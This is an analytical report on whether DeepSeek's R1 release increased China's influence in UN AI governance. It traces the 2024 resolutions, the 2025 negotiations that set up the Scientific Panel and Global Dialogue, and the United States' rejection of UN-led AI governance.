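# China's role in UN AI governance after DeepSeek

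## How does the UN handle AI, and where did China stand before DeepSeek?

The United Nations has addressed artificial intelligence mainly through its General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on civilian AI, the first led by the United States and the second by China. That September, member states committed to creating two new bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), now 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI each year, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly meeting of governments and other participants. Talks on how the two bodies would work began in January 2025. That month DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released an AI model called R1 that performed nearly as well as the best American systems, cost far less to use and was free to download.

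The timing of events makes it hard to test whether R1 gave China more weight at the UN, meaning more ability to get its aims into agendas, texts and appointments and to win other states' support. *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) dates the first negotiating session to 17 January. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, so only one session came before it. Donald Trump returned to the US presidency the same day, and his administration later rejected UN-led governance of AI. Anything China gained after that date could be partly due to the model, the change in Washington, or what Chinese diplomats had already done in 2023 and 2024. Separating these causes requires knowing where China stood at the end of 2024.

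### What DeepSeek released

R1 is a reasoning model, one that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) reported that it performed about as well as o1, a leading OpenAI model of the time, in mathematics, coding and reasoning. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and $2.19 per million output tokens. VentureBeat gave o1's prices as $15 and $60, about 27 times as much. A low price to users doesn't prove that a model was cheap to train. IBM, in *DeepSeek*, attributes the burst of news coverage to the combination of near-top performance and low price. R1 was also an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters and run them. (Officials often call such models "open source", as DeepSeek does.) The licence allowed commercial use and let people train other models on R1's output, and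 DeepSeek added six smaller models for people without the hardware to run the full one. DeepSeek came close to the leading models even though the US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

### What a General Assembly resolution can do

Assembly resolutions, unlike those of the Security Council, do not bind states (Axios, *Scoop*, 2024). But the Assembly can use them to create a body, give tasks to UN agencies or ask the Secretary-General for a report. Diplomats drafting a new text also reuse phrases from earlier resolutions that every government has already accepted, and a government that objects to such a phrase has to explain why it did not object before.

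The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by consensus, which means that no state asked for a vote. Consensus does not necessarily mean that every state agrees, since a government that dislikes a text may keep quiet to avoid being in a small minority. In a recorded vote, the UN publishes each state's position, but the Assembly adopted both AI resolutions of 2024 by consensus. The closest thing to a count of their supporters is the list of states that sponsored each draft, though sponsoring a non-binding text has few consequences for a government.

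Much of the bargaining happens between blocs. The largest is the Group of 77 and China, more than 130 developing countries that negotiate jointly, with China aligned to them. If they all voted together, they would have a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly. However, their common position is not always China's. Developing countries were asking for technology, money and training at the UN long before anyone there discussed AI, so when the bloc wins a clause on these things, it is not necessarily a success for China.

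The commitment to the Panel and the Dialogue comes from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that member states reached at the Summit of the Future on 22 and 23 September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In November the Assembly's president, Philémon Yang, appointed the UN ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica as co-facilitators, who chair the talks and draft the text. Both steps came before R1, but DeepSeek could still have influenced the details, namely the mandates, the procedure for selecting experts, and the subjects for discussion. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a zero draft and four revisions of the resolution that settled these details. The Assembly adopted it in August 2025 and appointed the experts later.

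### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States led the first of the two resolutions, number 78/265. The draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), went out on 11 March with 55 sponsors, not including China. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been working since December to bring China in, according to Axios, and her diplomats took comments from 120 countries. At the request of developing countries, they added language on threats to jobs and the need for electricity and broadband. China signed on "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg News in *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 21 March. The resolution had 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to Lederer's Associated Press report,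 *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (2024).

The General Assembly then adopted China's own resolution, 78/311, on 1 July, also by consensus. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) reproduces the draft of 25 June, whose first 28 sponsors included Cuba, Iran, Pakistan, Nigeria and Indonesia but no Western state. Four African countries (Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia) were among the first sponsors of both the American and the Chinese drafts. Within a week, China's draft had more than 140 sponsors. Bloomberg News counts the United States among them, while Lederer writes only that the US supported the resolution.

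China's resolution had more than 140 co-sponsors and the American one had 123, but this gap is weak evidence of a Chinese lead. China's text was narrower. It dealt with capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI, and few governments have a reason to oppose that. It also came second, after the US had already done much of the work of finding language everyone could accept.

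The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), the adopted text of 78/311, shows how much of that language carried over. Near the start, the Assembly declares that member states should enjoy "equal opportunities" in designing, developing, deploying and using AI, "while respecting intellectual property rights". Paragraph 5 encourages richer countries to offer training, joint laboratories, AI centres and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". Under this standard UN wording, a company or government that owns a technology can still refuse to share it. The American resolution uses the same phrase more than once. Both texts therefore encourage support for developing countries but do not entitle them to it.

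The most pointed clause is paragraph 6, in which the Assembly calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the life cycle of AI systems. The clause names no country, but China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, applied it to the United States on the day of adoption. Lederer reports that he attacked a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, and said that such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. The wording fits US chip export controls equally well, as does a passage in the preamble which notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter could hinder AI development. Chinese diplomats can read that passage as a description of US sanctions. American diplomats, who regard their controls as lawful, could accept it without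 conceding anything, which is presumably why it stayed in the text.

China's resolution (78/311) takes its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI almost word for word from the American one (78/265), including "full respect, promotion and protection of human rights". Paragraph 3 adds that human rights and fundamental freedoms must be respected. This language answers Western demands. Nate Evans, a spokesperson for the US mission, made a similar point in an agency report carried by LatestLY, saying the Chinese resolution "was negotiated so it would further the vision and approach" of the American one. But its human rights provisions are weaker. The American resolution called on states to refrain from or cease using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, and the Chinese one has no equivalent. It also omits "privacy preserving" from the definition and does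 not use the word "privacy" anywhere else.

Both resolutions address open-source AI. The American text encourages research on the role of open-source systems in closing digital divides. In the Chinese text, the Assembly notes "the positive benefits of open-source software, open models and open data" together with their potential risks, and paragraph 7 asks states to weigh benefits and risks when they scale up open-source use. China was therefore promoting open models at the UN more than six months before R1, in balanced terms that the US readily accepted. Similar wording in texts from 2025 need not be a result of R1.

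Both resolutions leave out military AI. Fu told reporters that the military side was also very important and that China broadly supported the idea of a separate Assembly resolution on it.

China got less on the UN's role than its diplomats sometimes suggest. Fu said that China wanted to highlight the central role the UN should play in AI governance. But in paragraph 12, the Assembly supports a "central and coordinating role in international development cooperation", which is a different and much less contested matter. On AI capacity-building, it says only that the UN system has "an important role". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs omits the qualification from its summary of the resolution, saying that the text supports the UN "in playing a central role". The draft of 25 June already contained the limit, so China either gave way earlier or never asked for more in writing. Either way, the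 Assembly did not endorse UN leadership of AI governance in July 2024.

Bloomberg News called the resolution "largely symbolic", which seems a fair description of its immediate effects. It achieved more diplomatically, because China had put its preferred subject on the Assembly's agenda under its own name, with American support, and now had an agreed text to build on.

### China's initiatives and the Group of Friends

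Chinese diplomats quickly built on the July resolution, 78/311. Their groundwork was the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that President Xi Jinping had announced in October 2023. According to Foreign Minister Wang Yi, the Chinese government and the UN Secretariat held a first training workshop in Shanghai within two months of the resolution, with participants from nearly 40 countries. In late September 2024, China published an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, which offers developing countries cooperation on infrastructure and training. The plan's opening, which Backer (2025) quotes in *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)*, cites the resolution and repeats its wording on the UN's role, this time including the limit to development cooperation.

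Wang went further in his speech that month to a meeting on AI capacity-building that China hosted with Zambia. He called for an AI governance mechanism within the UN that would involve all countries, and said AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) quote the speech in *Framing AI at the UN*, a study of 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. They coded passages by theme and counted how often themes occurred together. Of the 412 overlaps between AI and another theme, 165 were with development, 121 with governance, and only 7 with hegemony and the West, so Wang's line on hegemony was untypical. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło describe the usual approach as deliberate ambiguity, with broad principles that suit many political systems and silence on surveillance and enforcement. Their published figures combine the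 two years, so they cannot show whether Chinese speeches changed after R1.

The most lasting result of 2024 was the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China and Zambia co-chair. At the UN, a "group of friends" is an informal group of states with a shared interest. It has no formal power, but it gives its chairs a reason to convene other states and a place to test proposals.

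Accounts of the Group's origin conflict. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, writes that the Group, with eighty countries and UN entities, tabled the 2024 resolution. That cannot be right, because the Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 July 2024 and the Group first met on 3 December, the date on which Lingua Sinica, in *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends*, says it was formally established. UN Web TV, in *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation*, describes that meeting as a follow-up to the resolution, and Fu gave the same order of events in a speech to the Security Council later in December. The error makes a group that China assembled after the resolution passed look like a bloc of eighty countries that produced it. Representatives of more than 80 countries did attend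 the first meeting, but that does not mean their countries joined the Group or agreed with it. China Daily, in *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*, lists the United States, France and the United Kingdom among those attending.

### Four signs of weight

Four indicators that anyone can check give a reasonable estimate of a state's influence at the UN, which nobody can measure directly, but each indicator can be misread.

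- Wording won. This means phrases that China proposed and that survive into an adopted text, preferably against resistance. A phrase that the Group of 77 also demanded, or that already stood in the American resolution, counts for much less.
- Votes and sponsors. Recorded votes are the better evidence. Sponsor lists are useful mainly for who is on them and how early they signed.
- Posts held, such as chairs, co-facilitators and seats on expert bodies. At the end of 2024 China co-chaired a group that it had itself proposed, while the talks on the Panel and the Dialogue were in the hands of Spain and Costa Rica.
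- Other states' adoption of China's proposals. Governments may join organizations that China sets up, or take over its positions in their own statements. Sending a diplomat to a meeting is a much weaker signal.

If China improved on any of these after January 2025, that alone would not show that DeepSeek was the cause, since China was already making gains in 2024 without it. The case would be stronger if the gains came on issues where R1 plausibly changed minds, such as open models or the affordability of AI, and stronger still if delegates from other countries cited R1 as a reason.

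## What did China and the developing countries win in the August 2025 resolution?

The Group of 77 and China won much of the capacity-building language it wanted but little of the control over the Panel that it had asked for. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which sets out how the Panel and the Dialogue work, by consensus on 26 August 2025. UN General Assembly records show that the Assembly's president submitted the draft, so there is no list of sponsors, and adoption by consensus left no recorded vote. Comparing the final text with the detailed demands the bloc set out on 14 March shows which ones were met, but China's own contribution is much harder to identify.

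### How the Panel and the Dialogue work

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), covers only civilian AI. The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. Each year they must publish a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They can also issue shorter briefs on single themes. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who update the Assembly up to twice a year.

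The Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly then appoints. He has to weigh expertise, discipline, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to people nominated by member states. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so.

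The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society attend the same plenary meeting, which includes a high-level segment for governments. The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue. Paragraph 4 of the resolution lists seven subjects for discussion, including safety, human rights, capacity gaps and open AI models. Two co-chairs write a summary afterwards.

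Neither body can regulate anything. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) describes the arrangements as "mostly powerless" but able to influence what governments discuss. Funding is also limited. The Secretary-General has to provide staff from existing resources, and the Assembly encourages governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The bloc had asked for that transparency in March.

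### The bloc's demands and the final text

The co-facilitators, ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, consulted member states in January and February 2025. On 28 February they circulated the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It provided for a selection committee to oversee nominations to the Panel, "connected" tracks for governments and other participants in the Dialogue, and non-binding outputs. In a UN cover letter (2025), they described the paper as a synthesis of the main points on which states converged.

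Positions had converged less than that implied. Two weeks later Iraq's delegation delivered the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which welcomed the paper as a good foundation but "strongly" rejected the selection committee. The bloc wanted government representatives to form a plenary, member states to elect a bureau, and independent scientists to staff the working groups, a structure similar to that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The table compares the bloc's main demands with the text the Assembly adopted.

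| Demand, 14 March 2025 | Final text, 26 August 2025 | Result | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plenary of government representatives, with a bureau that states elect | Forty experts serve in a personal capacity and elect their own chairs, who brief the Assembly | Refused | 1 |
| No selection committee | The Secretary-General recommends a list and the Assembly appoints | Won | 3 |
| Separate tracks for governments and stakeholders | One shared plenary with a governmental segment; separate consultations among governments on the follow-up | Partly won | 5, 8 |
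| A fixed location for the Dialogue | Geneva and New York alternate | Refused | 5 |
| Policy recommendations or similar outcomes from the Dialogue | A co-chairs' summary each year, and later "common understandings" among governments | Partly won | 7, 8 |
| No high-level review of the Panel or the Dialogue | The Assembly "may" consider their continuation during the Compact review | Partly won | 12 |
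| Fellowships or training through the Panel | None; only voluntary travel support for participants from developing countries | Refused | 11 |
| A focus on sustainable development | A stated aim of the Dialogue, but absent from the Panel's mandate | Partly won | 1, 4 |
| Capacity-building | A subject for the Dialogue, and a task for UN agencies | Won | 4(b), 9 |

By this count the bloc won two demands outright, four in part and lost three, but the demands were not equally important. The government plenary was the core of its proposal, and losing it was a bigger setback than the alternating venue. The win on the selection committee is also smaller than it looks. The bloc opposed a committee because it wanted states to elect the bureau and scientists to be chosen within a structure that states oversaw. Under paragraph 3, however, the Secretary-General draws up the list. On capacity-building,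 the Assembly only encourages UN agencies to take the Panel's and the Dialogue's work into account, within their existing mandates and resources.

The European Union had the opposite priorities. According to the UN's account of the adoption meeting, Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, said it had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's openness to non-governmental participants. The EU conceded most on those two points.

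The bloc's emphasis had shifted by then. At the adoption, Iraq read out the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which put capacity-building "first and foremost" among the bloc's priorities. It also mentioned participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and a strong intergovernmental framework, but not a government plenary.

### Why the bloc rejected the June draft

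The co-facilitators issued a zero draft on 19 March, five days after the bloc's statement. CADE, a civil-society project, reported in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) that the Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to run the Panel, and the Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to its work. The draft would have given states some elected seats but left the Secretary-General's appointees in charge.

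After five readings, the co-facilitators moved closer to the bloc. In the first revision, of 15 May, they proposed a "Plenary on AI", a body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year and discuss the Panel's work. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the Plenary would have elected ten members of an Independent Appointment Committee from states' nominees, the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten, and the committee would have chosen the Panel. The bloc would have had something like its government plenary, but also the kind of committee it had rejected.

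The UN's second revision (2025), dated 4 June, contained neither. The Secretary-General would now recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint. Civil-society groups disliked the change, and Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) describes the new draft as a "clear regression" towards a state-led process. Global Partners Digital reported on 17 June that the Group of 77 and China had also objected, saying it was not in a position to support the text.

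The bloc probably rejected the June draft, even though it dropped the committee the bloc had opposed, because of the other cuts the co-facilitators had made. They had removed the Plenary, reduced updates to the Assembly from two a year to one, and cut the text on capacity-building in the Dialogue to "capacity gaps". Global Partners Digital writes that the bloc wanted institutional arrangements to help developing countries shape their own AI policies and laws, and the June draft had none.

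The UN's third revision (2025) came a week later, on 24 June, and much of it addressed these complaints. The co-facilitators restored the second yearly update, expanded the clause on capacity gaps to cover access to AI applications and high-performance computing, and added a paragraph on capacity-building. They probably did so to win the bloc back, although they did not give their reasons in the draft.

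The drafts also don't show who asked for the appointment committee to be removed. The bloc is an obvious candidate, since it had opposed such a committee in March. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, reports that Iran insisted that the selection of experts remain "firmly under the authority of Member States". But governments that wanted an independent Panel also had reason to drop the committee, because a government plenary would have elected half its members. Outsiders could not watch the bargaining. Rahimi-Midani notes that the organizers invited civil society, academia and industry only twice in eight months, for a couple of hours each time.

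### From a resolution to "common understandings"

Governments also disagreed about what should follow the first Dialogues. The bloc wanted the Dialogues to lead to a negotiated result. The first revision included a declaration for the Assembly to adopt. In the second, the co-facilitators offered only a chapter on AI governance in the review of the Global Digital Compact. The third revision, the most ambitious version, provided for a separate Assembly resolution on AI governance before that review.

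By the UN's fourth revision (2025), dated 17 July, the proposed resolution had become a "declaration reflecting common understandings", which governments would negotiate and other participants could endorse. The final text replaces the declaration with "consultations" among governments, which the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold to agree on common understandings. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the idea of a resolution as contentious but does not name the states that opposed it. Global Partners Digital had urged negotiators to avoid outcomes that only states negotiate.

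The declaration disappeared from the text after Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) tried to close the talks. Their letter of 17 July put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, which meant it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected before 1 p.m. the next day. At least one delegation evidently did, because the adopted text differs from the July draft, and the UN's list of documents, reproduced in the blog post *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), includes a fifth revision dated 1 August. The published letters and drafts do not identify who objected.

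In the late changes, governments lost the declaration but regained "due consideration" for their nominees, which had been dropped from the July draft. The limit of two members per nationality also returned. The bloc seems to have traded a stronger follow-up for a larger part in nominations, one of the priorities it named in August. This is a guess based on the wording, and any state worried about American or Chinese dominance of the Panel might have wanted the nationality limit. Kenya's UN ambassador, Ekitela Lokaale, said that ambassadors often had to step in to break stalemates (Mwaniki, 2025, *Kenya plays lead role in landmark UN deal on AI governance*).

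### What China did itself

Kenya, rather than China, negotiated for the bloc. Its lead negotiator was Tony Oweke, a digital adviser at Kenya's UN mission who later joined the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank. CFR's *Tony Oweke* credits him with bargaining for the creation of both bodies and then representing the bloc in talks on their design. China may well have shaped the bloc's positions in private. Chatham House writes that China worked with the Group of 77 in the earlier Compact talks and promoted state-centred governance and strict sovereignty. The demand for a government plenary fits those preferences, but it also fits what Iran wanted, and many developing countries had their own reasons for wanting seats.

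China's best-documented statements date from the adoption or later. At the adoption, according to Rahimi-Midani, its delegate pointed to the AI conference China had held in July 2025, where it launched an action plan and proposed a new international organization, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A month later Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, called the resolution "a significant step forward" and said that China supported the UN as the "main channel" in global AI governance. He hoped that WAICO and the Dialogue would reinforce each other. In resolution 79/325, the Assembly placed two bodies "within the United Nations" but did not make the UN the main channel, and it left open how the two bodies should rank against other forums.

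The wording is better evidence of Chinese influence. In paragraph 9 the Assembly refers to "enhancing international cooperation on artificial intelligence capacity-building", which is almost exactly the title of China's 2024 resolution, 78/311. The phrase first appeared in the third revision. It shows that negotiators were using the subject and language China had established a year earlier, though it doesn't prove that a Chinese diplomat proposed it.

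DeepSeek could plausibly have mattered most to paragraph 4(g), which makes "open-source software, open data and open artificial intelligence models" a subject for the Dialogue. This clause also first appeared in the third revision, five months after R1's release. But resolution 78/311 had already listed the same three items together, and the bloc's March statement did not mention open models, even though R1 was already famous. R1's success may have made some delegations keener to include the clause in June, but the drafts contain no sign of this.

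### The Panel's members and its first report

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 people recommended by Secretary-General António Guterres, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. IISD (2026), a sustainable-development research institute, lists two members each from China, the United States and Germany, and one each from 34 other countries. China thus has as many seats as the cap allows, and the same number as its main rival, the United States. Since members serve in a personal capacity, this is only weak evidence of Chinese influence. In March the Panel elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

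Governments have worried about the Panel's independence for different reasons. In the UN's record of the appointment (2026), Ukraine's representative objected to the Russian nominee's alleged links with state institutions, and Britain's representative urged the members to publish rules on how they use evidence and handle disagreement. The EU later asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest when members have ties to technology companies or national research institutes. Ressa answered such concerns at a briefing to the Assembly on 19 June 2026, citing continuing disclosure, confidentiality rules and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents (UN, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Bengio added that members who disagreed with the report could not veto it but could have their dissent stated at its end, an option nobody used.

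At the same briefing, Uruguay asked on the bloc's behalf whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and how the Panel would deal with intellectual-property barriers to sharing technology. Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations, that it would quickly become politicized if it did, and that it was up to governments to bring their values and choices to the Dialogue. His answer follows from the mandate. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the co-facilitators added the word "non-prescriptive" in that revision, and the bloc accepted it in August. The bloc's members also disagreed about recommendations. India supported Uruguay's statement but then asked the Panel to avoid "policy prescription", while Brazil expected recommendations based on evidence.

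The Panel launched its report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Dialogue in Geneva, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026). The report is preliminary because the members had less than five months to write it. The first full annual report is due in 2027. When the members were appointed in February, China asked that the Panel make capacity-building a "core issue". So far, capacity-building shares one of the Panel's seven working groups with management frameworks and reliability. Another group studies the economic effects of AI, including its effects on development.

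### The tests in 2027

The second Dialogue will take place in New York in 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation, which usually meets in May. The Dialogue's co-chairs will lead the consultations on common understandings. These consultations give the bloc another chance at the negotiated result it failed to secure in 2025, because the Assembly did not specify what form the understandings should take. They could be a short list of topics or something close to the abandoned declaration.

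The result will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. There the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. China would clearly gain if governments named the UN as the main channel for AI governance, or repeated the 2024 call for a "non-discriminatory business environment". New money for capacity-building would benefit the whole bloc. The Assembly's president will appoint two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. China, which counts itself among the developing countries, could seek the developing-country post or back a partner for it.

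## Why does the United States reject UN-led AI governance, and does that help China?

The US government argues that the UN has no mandate to govern AI, that international rules slow innovation, and that authoritarian governments can use such forums for their own ends. Its opposition has made China look like the more cooperative power, but China hasn't gained any leading posts in the new UN bodies. The US has also been less consistent in its actions than in its speeches. It let the August 2025 resolution pass without a vote, forced a vote on the Panel's members six months later, and then sent an official to the first Dialogue.

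### The American case

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) sets out the administration's policy. A passage headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" lists organizations that have proposed AI frameworks, including the UN, the G7, the G20 and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards. The White House complains that too many of these efforts call for "burdensome regulations", promote cultural agendas at odds with American values, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

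The complaint about China is narrower than some accounts suggest. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as a concern about the Chinese Communist Party, but the passage mentions only companies, which have no vote in the General Assembly. US officials later widened the complaint. In February 2026, Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, told the Assembly that the US would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

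The 2025 negotiations only partly support this fear. Iran's delegate complained at the adoption that the text "largely disregarded" the priorities of the Group of 77 and China, including the government plenary, according to the UN transcript. The Panel has as many American members as Chinese ones. Lovelace also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN chose the 40 experts, and this objection was stronger. Secretary-General Guterres said that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates, but the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine, which objected to one Russian member, had to abstain on all 40.

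In the same speech, Lovelace called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence," according to the UN's summary, and urged the organization to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. This is a weak objection to the two bodies as they stand, since neither can regulate anything. The Dialogue also covers human rights, which she listed among the UN's "core missions," and the US itself brought civilian AI to the Assembly in 2024. The objection is stronger when applied to what the UN might do next, because China wants the UN to be the "main channel" of AI governance and some smaller states want binding rules. Panama's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that the world urgently needed an international regulatory framework.

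The White House's alternative is to spread American technology. Under the Action Plan, the government will help companies export complete packages of chips, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". Countries that build on American systems would adopt many American standards without any UN text. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) warns that governments worried about their sovereignty may prefer a model they can download and control to a contract with a US provider.

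Under the plan, the State and Commerce departments were to use the US position in these forums to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". The plan did not call for the US to leave them. CSIS notes that the administration has since tried to shrink the role of international bodies altogether, a different strategy that leaves fewer Americans in the forums to counter that influence.

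### The speeches of 24 and 25 September 2025

China's Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the disagreement public in speeches at a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025. The United Nations transcript shows that Ma spoke immediately before Kratsios, so his remarks were not a rebuttal to Kratsios's speech, though they can read like one.

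Ma asked for an "open, inclusive, fair and non-discriminatory environment for technological development", close to the wording of China's 2024 resolution. He rejected "high fences around a small yard" and "artificially imposed technological barriers". CSIS takes both phrases as clear references to US export controls, though he named no country. He also promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy.

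According to Axios (2025), Kratsios said the US "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies at "centralized control and global governance of AI". He argued that broad over-regulation concentrates power, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He called social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called existential risk" ideological fixations that hold back progress. He offered cooperation between sovereign nations instead of "bureaucratic management", and American technology that partners could use to build their own AI systems. He did not mention China or respond to the point about barriers.

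Kratsios and Ma both appealed to sovereignty. Kratsios meant that no outside body should make rules for the United States, while Ma, speaking the next day, meant that every state should have an equal part in making the rules. Ma's meaning is more attractive to governments of countries that have no leading AI companies.

The US did not attend the formal launch of the Dialogue on 25 September. In the official English text of his speech there, Ma said that AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". CSIS quotes the phrase as "a game of the club of wealthy nations". He also warned against "overstretching" the concept of national security, which the US usually cites to justify chip controls.

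According to CSIS, the US was alone in opposing multilateral governance that week. But the other speakers did not necessarily side with China. In the Security Council, Pakistan's defence minister praised China's 2024 resolution as a "landmark achievement", while Sierra Leone's foreign minister praised the American one. Guyana and Panama welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue without crediting China for them. Even Russia, which had supported the new bodies in August, doubted that the Security Council should discuss AI in general.

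### From sponsor to opponent

American policy had been moving in this direction for some time, though unevenly. CSIS lists forums and texts that Washington had supported earlier, including the AI principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, during Trump's first term, and the UN General Assembly's first AI resolution under Biden. In February 2025 the US declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which China signed.

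Six months later, on 26 August, the US let the resolution that set up the Panel and the Dialogue pass without a vote. At the same meeting, it asked for a vote on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1. On the AI resolution, the American delegate thanked Costa Rica and Spain for "so ably steering this text to consensus". She described the Panel as a non-binding scientific process and distanced the US only from the references to gender and to the UN's development goals. Argentina disassociated itself from the entire resolution.

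She did object to one part of the design, the negotiation of "common understandings" after the Dialogue. She said governments had no need to agree on them, and that negotiating them would spoil the Dialogue as a place for frank discussion. The US therefore probably opposed the negotiated declaration that was removed from the draft that summer.

The Action Plan was already a month old by then, so it cannot by itself explain why the American position hardened. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for an Assembly committee on 27 October, called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". The administration was also withdrawing from international organizations more generally. Basu notes that it left several at the start of 2026, including two that deal with digital rights and cybersecurity training. The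 vote of 12 February fits this pattern. Eight days later, Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

The rejection still left room for some contact. In June, a State Department official said the US opposed global AI standards but saw value in coordinating on real-world harms (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). In July, the US attended the first Dialogue in Geneva, which it had called an overreach five months earlier, though only at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke there about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

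### What the February vote measured

The Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 member states have no recorded position, so the vote does not show the view of the whole membership. Argentina, despite its stand in August, neither voted no nor abstained.

America's allies voted in favour, and their statements show that they were supporting the independent Panel they had argued for in 2025. Speaking for the EU and other countries including Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea, Cyprus asked the 40 members to protect the Panel's "scientific excellence and independence". Britain also stressed independence and rigour. The allies' votes show disagreement with Washington but are little evidence of sympathy for Beijing.

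The developing countries also had their own reasons. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, regretted that anyone had called a vote and asked for affordable financing and technology transfer, according to the group's text of the statement. A UN advisory body had proposed a scientific panel to governments in 2024, and China had proposed neither the Panel nor the list of members. China benefited from the vote mainly because it voted with a large majority that included most of America's friends, while the US voted with Paraguay. That helps China's reputation, but it is poor evidence that other states support Chinese proposals.

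### Does American opposition leave a gap for China?

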